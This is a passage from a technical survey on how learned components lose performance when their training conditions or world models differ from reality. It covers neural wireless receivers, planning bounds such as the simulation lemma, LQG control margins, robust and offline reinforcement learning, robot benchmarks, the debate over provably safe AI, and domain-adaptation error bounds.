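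For comparison, a second network of the same design was trained on an equal number of line-of-sight channels. The two were about equally accurate at low SNR, but the first was better at moderate and high SNR, even though it had been trained on a different kind of channel from those in the test.

No estimator can beat the matched optimum on average, so the retrained network must have fallen short of it. A retrained network is therefore not always a good stand-in for the matched optimum, and comparing the two networks here would give a negative penalty. As theory predicts, the linear estimator was more accurate at every SNR with the covariance of the line-of-sight channels than with that of the scattered ones.

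Tang and colleagues suggest that the scattered channels were more varied, so the network learned more from them about the spatial patterns common to both scenarios. This is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by training on a mixture of the two channel types or on more line-of-sight channels.

### Fading that the receiver never met

The clearest failure comes from a system with no pilots. In *Spectrum Adaptation of AI-Native Autoencoder Communications with Transfer Learning*, Sagduyu and Erpek (2026) train a transmitter and a receiver together as one network, which sends 8 bits in 16 uses of the channel. One of their two channels only adds Gaussian noise. The other includes Rayleigh fading, which multiplies the signal by a random complex number, and hardware imperfections, such as a slight frequency error between transmitter and receiver.

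The system trained without fading had a high error rate on the fading channel at every SNR, and more antennas hardly helped. The receiver had learned to decode signals that arrive without rotation, but fading rotates the signal's phase by a random angle, which is more than 90 degrees half the time. A higher SNR reduces the noise but doesn't correct this rotation, so the errors remain.

The system trained only with fading transferred well to the channel without fading, where its error rate fell steadily as the SNR rose. A third system was trained on both channels, as in 3GPP's case 3. Without fading, it was nearly as good as the system trained for that channel, and with fading, its error rate also fell steeply as the SNR rose.

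### A receiver that learned its pilots

A simulation can be too narrow without its designer noticing. In *Fixed pilot sequences can overstate the gains of learned MIMO-OFDM receivers*, Tasin and Al-Imran (2026) study links whose power amplifier works close to its limit, where it is most efficient but distorts strong signals. Several groups have proposed neural receivers to undo this distortion.

The pilots go through the same amplifier as the data. The simplest channel estimate divides each received pilot by the pilot the transmitter meant to send, so the amplifier's distortion ends up in the estimate. In the simulated links, this made the estimate wrong by about 14% on a typical subcarrier, in a pattern that depends on the pilot sequence. If the simulator always sends the same sequence, the pattern never changes, and a network can learn to cancel it without learning anything general about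 the amplifier.

Tasin and Al-Imran trained a neural receiver of an established design, either with one fixed pilot sequence or with a new random sequence in every batch. The table shows how its bit error rate at 30 dB differs from that of a conventional receiver.

| Pilots in training | Training steps | On the fixed sequence | On three other sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sequence | 4,000 | −28.7% | +7.9% |
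| Random sequences | 4,000 | −28.2% | −29.0% |
| One fixed sequence | 36,000 | −48.1% | −39.1% |
| Random sequences | 36,000 | −47.8% | −48.7% |

After short training on one pilot sequence, the neural receiver showed a gain of 29% on that sequence but did worse than the conventional receiver on others, a failure that a test on the training sequence alone would have missed. This matters in 5G, where pilots change with time and cell identity. On the other sequences, the receiver made about 50% more errors than one trained on random sequences. The two receivers differ only in their training pilots, so this comparison comes close to measuring the mismatch penalty.

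Longer training reduced the excess to about 19%. The gap between the fixed sequence and the others shrank from about 37 percentage points to 9, but that estimate comes from only three training runs and has an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 18.5. Much of the remaining gap also appeared with a perfectly linear amplifier, so the network must have used some other regularity of the fixed pilots. Tasin and Al-Imran did not identify it.

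Longer training does not always help. For a second network, which had separate weights for each subcarrier, ten times more training widened the gap from 27 to 37 points. Such a network can store the error pattern subcarrier by subcarrier. When all subcarriers shared weights, the gap was 1.5 points.

Smoothing the channel estimate across neighbouring subcarriers, which requires no training, was competitive with neural receivers. It averages out much of the pattern, and at 30 dB it reduced errors on all 107 sequences tested, by 30% on average. The neural receiver with long training on random pilots made 26% fewer errors than smoothing at 30 dB, but 33% more at 18 dB. Smoothing works this well only if the echoes arrive close together, because the channel then varies slowly from one subcarrier to the next.

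### Does broader training explain the results?

In most of these experiments, networks trained on broad or hard conditions also worked on narrow or easy ones, but not the other way round. Networks trained on a wide range of channel strengths, on fading, on scattered paths or on random pilots did well on narrower conditions. Those trained on weak channels, on no fading or on one pilot sequence did badly on broader ones, though longer training recovered much of the loss for the network trained on one pilot sequence.

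Broader training is usually also harder in these experiments, but the pilot experiment varied only breadth. Random pilots were no harder to learn from, since after equal training both receivers did equally well on the fixed sequence. The receiver trained on random pilots transferred better because its training was broader. Difficulty alone would not be enough for good transfer. A receiver trained in very strong noise but without fading has a hard task, but its training includes no rotated signals.

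Broad training can still cause a large loss. Suppose the true channel variance is 1, the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, and a network was trained on channels of variance 5. Its training data cover all the inputs it will receive, and with enough data it matches the linear estimator for variance 5. By the formula above, its error is then 1.56, compared with 0.91 for the matched optimum and 1 for a receiver that ignores the signal and always answers zero. Broad training prevents gaps in the training data but not the loss from a wrong prior, which at low SNR is larger when the prior is too wide than when it is too narrow.

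How broad the training must be also depends on what the receiver observes. Sagduyu and Erpek's receiver has no pilots, so when fading begins, the same received signal stands for different bits than before, which is a concept shift. Ye and colleagues' receiver observes the pilots and the data through the same channel, so a change in the channel mostly changes which combinations of the two occur. The rule for reading the data using the pilots stays nearly the same. This is closer to covariate shift, which may partly explain why their receiver lost so little.

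The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to choosing training data, but the evidence for it comes from a few simulations. None of them varied the breadth of the training data in steps while keeping the difficulty and the amount of training fixed.

### What fine-tuning recovers

If a receiver fails on a new channel, its owner can continue training it on data from that channel. Sagduyu and Erpek tried this with the system trained without fading, using four antennas at each end. They retrained only the first one, two or three blocks of both the transmitter and the receiver, which hold 13%, 27% and 40% of the weights respectively, and froze the rest.

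Retraining each additional block lowered the error rate on the fading channel. Retraining a moderate number of blocks brought it nearly as low as retraining all of them, and the error rate no longer levelled off at high SNR. Fine-tuning also needed less time and energy than training a new system from random weights.

Sagduyu and Erpek explain this result by saying that the first layers of the receiver can learn to undo the fading and pass on a signal like those the later layers were trained on. But their second experiment suggests that the first blocks are not always the best choice. They used a few batches of fading data to measure how strongly the error depended on each group of weights, then retrained the most sensitive groups. For a similar number of weights, this gave lower error rates than retraining the first blocks, and the selected groups included some deep in the network.

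All the reported tests after fine-tuning use the fading channel, so they do not measure how well the adapted system still works without fading. A system trained from the start on a mixture of the two channels worked on both, but this approach needs data from each in advance.

Fine-tuning needs known bits sent over the new channel, which takes transmission time on a real link. In this system, fine-tuning must also change the transmitter. In a simulation, the transmitter can learn from the receiver's errors using derivatives of the simulated channel, but a real channel does not provide these derivatives. The transmitter and receiver must also switch to their new weights at the same time.

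## Planning and control with a wrong model of the dynamics

When a component acts on its environment, its errors compound over the steps of a task, because its own actions determine which states it encounters. A robot that missteps has to make its next decision from a position that its training may hardly have covered, whereas a receiver that decodes one block of data wrongly still gets the next block through the same channel. If the component also plans, by searching its model for the best course of action, the search favours actions whose results the model overestimates.

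### The simulation lemma

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the component chooses an action and receives a reward, here between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by g^t. The discount g (no longer a signal-to-noise ratio) is below 1, so no value can exceed 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is 10 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99.

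Suppose a model has the right rewards, but in every state its next-state distribution can differ from the true one by up to e in total variation. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, bounds the gap between a fixed policy's true value V and its value V′ in the model.

1. The value of a state is its reward plus g times the expected value of the next state. When one subtracts V′ from V, the rewards cancel. What remains is g times the change in the expected V caused by the wrong probabilities, plus g times the expected gap V − V′ at the next state.
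2. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − g), so misplacing a probability of e changes the expected V by at most e/(1 − g).
3. Let Δ be the largest gap in any state. Then Δ ≤ ge/(1 − g) + gΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ ge/(1 − g)².

One factor of 1/(1 − g) is the value at stake in a single wrong transition, and the other is the number of steps over which such errors add up. If the model is 99% right at every step (e = 0.01), the bound is 0.9 out of 10 at g = 0.9, but 99 out of 100 at g = 0.99, where it guarantees almost nothing.

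The lemma bounds the gap, in either direction, between the performance the model predicts and the actual performance. Lecture slides by Jamieson also give it as an exact equation, in which the gap is the discounted sum of the one-step errors in expected value over the states that the policy visits in the model. An error therefore has no effect if it is in a state that the policy never reaches in the model, or if it only shifts probability between next states of equal value.

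### The tightest possible bound

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness of the lemma to its recursion, which allows the model to misplace a further e of probability at every step. After more than 1/e steps, it would have misplaced more than all of it. They instead follow the probability that the model and the true environment have in common. At least a fraction 1 − e of this overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)^t is left after t steps. Expected rewards can differ only on the rest, which gives

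|V − V′| ≤ Σ g^t [1 − (1 − e)^t] = 1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)).

For e = 0.01 the two bounds are as follows.

| Discount g | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No smaller bound can hold in general, because a simple example reaches this one. In the model, a machine earns 1 per step forever. In reality, it breaks down permanently with probability e at each step. With e = 0.01 and g = 0.99, its value is 100 in the model and 50.3 in reality. The risk of a breakdown has the same effect as lowering the discount from g to g(1 − e). When e is very small, the two bounds agree, so the original lemma is the best possible bound proportional to e.

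The tight bound is still large when the horizon is long. For an undiscounted 100-step task with e = 0.01, it allows an error of 36.6 out of 100. If the same model made 100 unconnected one-step predictions of rewards between 0 and 1, their expected total would be off by at most 1.

### Choosing the policy on the model

Now suppose the designer uses the model to choose the policy. Let π be the best policy in the true environment and π′ the best policy in the model. The mismatch penalty is

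V(π) − V(π′) = [V(π) − V′(π)] + [V′(π) − V′(π′)] + [V′(π′) − V(π′)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π′ is the best policy in the model. The simulation lemma bounds each of the other two, so the penalty is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy.

An example with two machines comes fairly close to this limit. Each machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good. In the model, machine A has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step and machine B has a slightly lower chance, so the planner chooses B. In reality, A never breaks down and B has a nearly 2% chance of breaking down at each step. At g = 0.99, B's value is about 50 in the model and 34 in reality, while A's true value is 100. The shortfall is about 17 and the mismatch penalty about 66. The penalty is much larger because machine A, which nobody tried, is better than the model predicts.

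### Errors that attract the planner

The lemma requires the error to stay below e for every action in every state. But a designer can measure the error only where there are data, and a planner may choose actions for which there are few data.

Suppose a planner has records of 101 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. One action succeeds 60% of the time and has been tried 10,000 times. The other 100 succeed 50% of the time, but each has been tried only four times. The chance that at least one of them succeeded in all four trials is 99.8%. A planner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost certainly predict a reward of 1 but get 0.5 on average, whereas a planner with a correct model would get 0.6. Each action's estimate is unbiased, but the estimate for the chosen action is biased upward, because the planner is more likely to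 choose an action it overestimates. Researchers call this model exploitation. It gets worse as the planner compares more options, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

A new policy can also take the system outside the training data when the environment has not changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) restates a formula for the probability of a whole trajectory in training relative to its probability in use. The formula multiplies two ratios at every step, one comparing the model's dynamics with the true dynamics and one comparing the old policy with the new. If each step contributed a ratio of 1.05, the product after 100 steps would be about 130. In effect, the new policy causes its own covariate shift, and it then depends on parts of the model that the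 data hardly constrain.

### Linear control

With the two machines, a tiny change in the model switches the choice from one to the other. In linear control, actions vary continuously and a small error causes a much smaller loss.

In linear quadratic control, the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, where x is the current state (a vector such as positions and velocities), u is the action, and A and B are matrices. The cost is quadratic in x and u. Under certainty equivalence, a designer estimates A and B from data and computes the controller that would be best if the estimates were exact. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if the estimates are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the mismatch penalty is at most a constant times ε². The controller's settings are off by an amount proportional to ε, but because the best settings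 minimize the cost, small deviations from them have no first-order effect on it. The estimation error typically falls as 1/√N with N samples, so the penalty falls as 1/N.

The simplest case has a single number as its state:

next x = ax + u + noise of variance 1.

If only the size of x matters, the best action is u = −ax, which cancels the dynamics and leaves a variance of 1. A designer whose estimate of a is off by d leaves a remainder of dx. The variance v then satisfies v = d²v + 1, so it settles at

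v = 1/(1 − d²).

| Coefficient error d | State variance | Mismatch penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 49 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The designer expects a variance of 1, which is also the matched optimum, so the shortfall equals the penalty. If the component only predicted the next state, and the current states had variance 1, the same model error would add d² to its squared prediction error, or 0.81 at d = 0.9. The controller loses more, 4.3, because each mistake makes the next state larger, which makes the next mistake larger too.

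The formula behind the table doesn't show how small the error must be in a larger system. The bound proved by Mania and colleagues includes the fifteenth power of one plus the largest of four matrix norms, a factor of 32,768 if that sum is 2. Their guarantee applies only while the whole bound is below the noise variance. They also compare their result with an earlier robust controller by Dean and colleagues. That controller's penalty is proportional to ε, but its guarantee holds for larger errors.

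In the scalar case, a controller that tolerates a wrong estimate of a has a higher variance when the estimate is right. Suppose the designer estimates a as 0.8 but knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 1.9. Cancelling 0.8 is best if the estimate is right, but if a is 1.9, d is 1.1 and the state grows without limit. Cancelling the midpoint, 1.1, keeps d at 0.8 or less and the variance at 2.8 or less. If a is in fact 0.8, the variance is then 1.10, compared with 1 from cancelling 0.8.

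### Doyle's counterexample

When a controller observes the full state, the optimal linear design in continuous time tolerates large errors in the assumed strength of its actuator. The system is guaranteed to remain stable as long as the actuator has more than half the assumed strength. Most controllers receive only noisy measurements, however. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller combines the same design with a Kalman filter, which uses the model of the dynamics to estimate the state from those measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no such guarantee.

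The proof is a single example with two state variables, one measurement and one actuator. Let f be the gain of the optimal controller, k the gain of the optimal filter, and m the true strength of the actuator relative to the strength in the model. The system is unstable if

m > 1 + 1/(fk), or if m < 1 − (f + k − 4)/(2fk).

With gains f = k = 10, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong or 8% too weak. With f = k = 100, the limits are 0.01% too strong and 1% too weak. The gains grow when the designer puts more weight on keeping the state small or assumes stronger disturbances, so either change reduces the tolerance. Engineers had often regarded both changes as ways to make a design less sensitive.

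Doyle's result is compatible with that of Mania and colleagues, who also prove a quadratic penalty for LQG control. For each system, the penalty is quadratic when the model error is small enough, but no single threshold works for every system. Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter for more noise than is present, which makes the estimates somewhat less accurate but helps the controller tolerate a wrong model.

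### Planning for the worst case

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model with a set of possible ones. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of distributions for the next state, such as all those within total variation e of the estimate. The planner then maximises the value under the least favourable of them:

V(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + g × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)}.

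If the sets contain the true distributions, the resulting policy does at least as well in reality as this formula predicts.

How much a robust planner gives up depends on its other options. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and has an estimated 1% chance of breaking down at each step, but the true chance could be anything from 0 to 2%. With a discount factor of g = 0.99, the machine's value is 50 by the estimate and 34 in the worst case. A robust planner would therefore choose another option with a certain value of 40. That choice gains 6 if the worst case is true and loses 10 if the estimate is right.

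Robust planning does not always improve the choice. In the example with machines A and B, the two risks are equally uncertain. The worst case is 2% for A and just under 2% for B, so the robust planner still chooses B. It correctly predicts a value of 34, but the penalty is still 66.

The formula also lets the least favourable distribution differ from one state to the next. This makes step-by-step calculation possible, but the result is often too pessimistic. For example, a robot's designer may not know the friction of a floor. The true friction is presumably similar everywhere, but the formula uses whichever value is worst at each step.

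### Pessimism and offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a component learns a policy from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. The usual remedy for model exploitation is to reduce each estimated value by an amount that reflects how uncertain it is. Suppose the estimate V′(π) is within b(π) of the true value for every policy π, and let π′ now be the policy with the highest V′ − b. Then for any other policy π,

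V(π′) ≥ V′(π′) − b(π′) ≥ V′(π) − b(π) ≥ V(π) − 2b(π).

The loss relative to the best policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. Without the deduction, the loss would also depend on b(π′), and model exploitation tends to select a π′ with a large b(π′).

In the example with 101 actions, suppose the deduction is 1/√n for an action with n trials. The well-tested action scores 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59, and an action that yielded a reward in all four of its trials scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the planner now makes the right choice. But if one of the rarely tried actions really yielded a reward 90% of the time, its score still could not exceed 0.5, and the planner would never choose it. A pessimistic planner stays close to what the records cover, even if there is something better elsewhere.

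### Randomized simulators

Engineers who train a policy in simulation often vary the simulator's friction, masses, delays and lighting at random, so that the policy has to work across the whole range. Suppose each simulator is the scalar system with its coefficient a drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 1.9. The best fixed controller again cancels a coefficient of 1.1, and its average variance over the simulators is 1.37, compared with 1 for a controller matched to each simulator. If the range were 2 or more wide, no fixed controller could stabilise every system in it.

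A policy with memory can do better, because it can estimate the coefficient a from how the state responds to its actions and adjust. It therefore loses less performance from randomization than a policy without memory, much as the neural receivers that observed pilots lost less on a new channel. Neither policy has any guarantee if the true coefficient is outside the range.

### Measurements by type of shift

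Nobody can compute e or d for large learned policies, so researchers change one part of a simulated environment at a time. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish five parts that can change: the initial state, the observations, the way the policy's actions are carried out, the dynamics and the rewards. They report that no method was best across all tasks and types of change in RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark that varies appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and the robot's body. Robust-Gymnasium, from 2025, disturbs observations, rewards, actions and the environment, and all the methods it covered showed substantial weaknesses. When Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms in a grid world, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part changed.

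*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) gives more detailed figures for robot arms that follow written instructions at a simulated tabletop. It tests 17 published policies on eight tasks, under 22 changes made before a task starts and 20 made while the robot is working. Without changes, the policies succeed 89% of the time on average. The table gives the policies' average success rates by type of change, calculated from the published scores.

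| Type of change | Before the task (%) | During the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task conditions, such as object positions | 45 | 43 |
| Environment | 74 | 63 |
| Observation | 47 | 78 |
| Execution of actions | 10 | 79 |
| State of the robot | 70 | 58 |
| Wording of the instruction | 87 | 89 |
| All changes | 57 | 63 |

The two columns cover different changes, so the figures in a row are not directly comparable. For example, moving the camera counts as a change of observation before the task but as a change of environment during it. The low figure for execution comes from a single change. Two policies still succeeded more than 70% of the time under that change, and the other fifteen succeeded at most 5% of the time.

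A high success rate in standard trials did not ensure a small loss when conditions changed during the task. The success rate of a policy called FastWAM fell from 97.8% to 70.1%, and that of another called π0.5 fell from 93.3% to 73.8%. In some trials, a policy still reached for the target object's usual place after the object had moved or disappeared.

All these drops are shortfalls rather than pure mismatch penalties, because a changed task may also be harder. A fine-tuning experiment gives some idea of the mismatch penalty. After training on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks with changed conditions, π0.5's success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3% when an obstacle blocked the usual path, so at least 76 points of its shortfall there were mismatch penalty. When the camera's calibration was wrong, fine-tuning raised its success rate only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Higher success was possible,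 since another policy, Cosmos Policy, reached 57.1% without that training.

Two changes together did far more damage than either alone. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5% of trials under one change and 99.2% under another. If the failures were independent, it would succeed in about 87% of trials under both, but it succeeded in only 12.9%. The other four policies in this test scored between 9% and 13%. These scores are all close to 12.5%, which a policy would get by always solving one of the eight tasks and never the others. The combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible. Training a policy on the combination would help show whether the loss comes from the mismatch with training or from the tasks becoming harder.

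In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, more frequent feedback helped only up to a point. Policies normally carry out a batch of actions before taking in a new image, which should let them correct mistakes before they compound. Across five policies and five kinds of disturbance, average success rose from 21.6% to 24.1% when policies took in images twice as often, but fell to 19.2% when they did so eight times as often. Pausing after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies. Replaying actions from an undisturbed run lowered success for all five.

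### Proofs that hold relative to a world model

Some researchers hope to replace such tests with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding three parts to powerful AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The degree of assurance depends on the world model, which may be anything from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to a description derived from the laws of physics.

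The proposal allows for a wrong model by assuming that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, the same expression as in Lobel and Parr's overlap argument. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this lower bound is 37%. For a controller that makes ten decisions a second, ε would have to be about one in 86 million for the bound to be 99% over a day.

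In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. In Doyle's example, an LQG controller is provably stable in its own model even when a very small error in that model would make the real system unstable. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete symbolic rules. A reply under Dickson's post cites the view that physicists do have complete laws for everyday conditions. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells as well as physical laws.

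Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model does not have to be exact if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can really happen. In the scalar system, the proof that the variance stays below 2.8 holds for every coefficient between 0.3 and 1.9, so nobody needs to know the true value. Ammann would also monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler backup controller if observations contradict the model. The main controller then needs only a proof that the backup could still recover the system over the next few steps, which keeps n small.

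A critic commenting on the post argued that useful overapproximations of this kind are not feasible for realistic problems, and that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. The point about monitoring is weak, since the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor tests the model. The feasibility objection is harder to answer, because a wider set of possible worlds is more likely to include the real one but makes the proof harder. In the scalar system, no fixed controller works once the range is 2 wide. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology. Ammann accepts a limit of this kind and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots but promising for electrical grids and supply chains.

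Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This does not follow for the models needed in safety proofs, because a plan can succeed if the model is right along the plan's path, whereas a safety proof has to cover every state the system might reach. People may also be unable to inspect the system's own model.

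A narrower specification can reduce what the model has to get right. For DNA synthesis machines, Ammann suggests modelling whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Omohundro, another co-author, would instead have a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and prove only that the machine cannot make anything else. That proof needs a model of the machine but not of human biology, and the board must judge whether the listed sequences are safe.

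## Bounds on error after a shift, from the distance between distributions

The simulation lemma bounds a planner's shortfall using the total variation between the model's dynamics and the true ones. The problem is similar but simpler for a component that only makes predictions, because its errors do not change its later inputs. The bounds for this case start with the error under the training distribution Q, which we can measure with labelled training data, and add a term that depends on the distance between Q and the distribution after the shift, P. They differ in what they assume about the loss and the shift.

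### Bounds that need only a distance

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on an example x, which here includes both the input and the output. The loss lies between 0 and 1. For a classifier it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. The average rises between training and use by

Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] ℓ(x).

This sum is largest if ℓ is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals the total variation. Therefore

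error under P ≤ error under Q + TV(P, Q).

The bound holds for any kind of shift. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a version that separates the distance between the input distributions from the average difference between the two labelling rules. It adds twice the total variation, although once is enough, as in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024). Tian also applies the bound in both directions, as in the planning argument. Apart from sampling error, the error under P of a classifier trained on Q then exceeds that of the best member of its family by at most 2TV plus twice the difference between the labelling rules.

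The total variation bound adds the same amount for a good classifier as for a bad one. A good classifier's errors are rare under Q, however, so P has to make rare events much more common to do damage. The chi-squared bound takes this into account. Let m be the average loss under Q. Because P and Q each sum to 1, subtracting m from the loss does not affect the change in the average, which becomes

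Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x) − 1] [ℓ(x) − m].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the root-mean-square sizes of the two brackets under Q. The mean square of the first bracket is the chi-squared divergence, and that of the second is the variance of the loss. This gives

error under P ≤ m + √(χ²(P||Q) × variance of the loss).

With 5% error, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the divergence is 1, the bound is 0.05 + √0.0475, or 26.8%. The error reaches this value if P makes every misclassified example 5.4 times as likely as before and every other example 0.77 times as likely.

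A stronger assumption is that no example is more than K times as likely under P as under Q. The error under P is then at most K times the error under Q. Suppose a classifier has 5% error on the population it was trained on, and is then used on only half of that population. P doubles the probability of each example in that half, so the total variation is 0.5, the chi-squared divergence is 1 and K is 2. The total variation bound on the error is 55%, the chi-squared bound is 26.8% and the ratio bound is 10%. The error reaches 10% if all the classifier's mistakes fall in that half.

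*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a family of bounds by Mansour and colleagues that use Rényi divergence, a generalisation of relative entropy with an adjustable order. At order 2 the bound is √((1 + χ²)m), which is 31.6% in this example, and at higher orders it approaches the ratio bound. Such multiplicative bounds go to zero as the error under Q does. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012), Ben-David warns that they can become meaningless if the error cannot get close to zero. For example, if 5% of the labels are random mistakes and K is 20, the ratio bound is 100%.

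The chi-squared and ratio bounds also fail if P produces anything that Q rules out, such as an image from a camera that has moved slightly. A bound based on Wasserstein distance can still work, but it needs a smooth loss. Suppose the loss changes by at most L when an example moves by a distance of 1, which makes it Lipschitz with constant L. If one pairs draws from P with draws from Q as in the definition of the distance, the losses in each pair differ by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

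loss under P ≤ loss under Q + L × W(P, Q).

A classifier's error is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. A loss that is 1 on errors and falls linearly to 0 at a distance γ from the nearest error is Lipschitz, with L = 1/γ. Replacing the error with this loss shows that the error under P is at most the share of training examples within γ of an error, plus W/γ.

### Many small changes

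Suppose a component has d independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and the mean of each rises by 0.1. The total variation is then 2Φ(0.05√d) − 1, where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, and the chi-squared divergence is e^(0.01d) − 1. The table gives the bounds for a classifier with 5% error in training. The last column gives the highest error such a classifier can have after the shift if the labelling rule stays the same.

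| Inputs | Total variation | Chi-squared divergence | Total variation bound | Chi-squared bound | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.105 | 17.6% | 12.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 0.383 | 1.72 | 43.3% | 33.6% | 26.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.886 | about 22,000 | 93.6% | over 100% | 93.5% |

With 1,000 inputs, the chi-squared bound is vacuous and the total variation bound, at 93.6%, is nearly so. A bound that uses only the distance and the error rate could hardly be lower, because it must hold for every classifier with that error rate, and some do almost that badly. If a classifier errs on the 5% of cases where the inputs have the highest sum, its error rises to 93.5%, because the shift moves the sum by 3.16 of its standard deviations. But if the errors depend on only one input, the error rises from 5% to at most 6.1%. If they depend only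 on the difference between two inputs, the error does not rise, because both inputs move by the same amount.

The Wasserstein distance grows more slowly, as 0.1√d, and is 3.16 for 1,000 inputs. The resulting bound adds 3 percentage points if the loss has L = 0.01 and 95 if it has L = 0.3, so whether the bound is useful depends on the loss.

### A distance seen through the family of classifiers

Ben-David and colleagues get a smaller distance by counting only differences that could matter to the classifiers under consideration. Let H be the family from which training selects a classifier. Any two members of H disagree on some set of inputs. Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to such a set. (The paper defines its divergence as twice this and then halves it in the bound.) Let h* be the member of H with the smallest sum of errors in the two environments,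 and call that sum λ. Then every member h satisfies

error under P ≤ error under Q + Δ + λ.

The proof has three steps.

1. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of h under P is therefore at most the error of h* under P plus the probability under P that they disagree.
2. That probability is at most Δ higher than the probability under Q that they disagree.
3. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The probability under Q that they disagree is therefore at most the sum of their errors under Q. The two errors of h*, one under P and one under Q, add up to λ.

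If every classifier in H applies a threshold to one of the 1,000 inputs, whether two of them disagree depends on at most two inputs. Δ is then at most 0.056 instead of 0.886. If H contains all linear classifiers, two of them can disagree exactly when the sum of the inputs is high, and Δ is 0.886 again. A richer family usually lowers λ but raises Δ.

Labelled training data give the error under Q, and Δ can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from both environments by training a second classifier to tell which environment an input came from. If the best classifier gets 30% of the inputs from each environment wrong, the estimate of Δ is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. The classifier has to come from the family of disagreement sets, and finding the best one is computationally intractable for most families. In practice people train an ordinary classifier, and if it misses a difference between the environments,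 the estimate is too low and the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

The allowance for sampling error is also large. For linear classifiers with 1,000 input features, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues gives an allowance of about 2 with 100,000 unlabelled examples from each environment, and about 0.08 with 100 million.

Measuring λ requires labels from P, which can be used to measure the classifier's error directly. A few such labels can also help in training. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted average of the errors in the two environments, with weight α on P. This average differs from the error under P by at most (1 − α)(Δ + λ). On sentiment classification data, intermediate weights worked better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

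The bound can be loose even without a shift. Suppose P = Q and the labels are noisy, so that the best classifier in the family has an error of 10%. Then λ is 20%, and the bound on that classifier's error is 30%. A related bound by Mansour and colleagues gives the correct 10%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* explains that this bound replaces the error of h under Q with the rate at which h disagrees with the best classifier for Q. The distance in this bound, called the discrepancy, also works for losses other than classification error. Kuroki and colleagues tightened the result in 2019 by fixing one of the two classifiers in the comparison, which also makes the distance easier to estimate.

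### When alignment raises the error

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues suggests a way to adapt a network. If the network converts its inputs into features that have the same distribution in both environments, Δ is zero for any classifier that uses those features. Domain-adversarial training is designed to produce such features. It adjusts them until a second network can no longer distinguish the environments, while keeping the error on labelled data from Q low.

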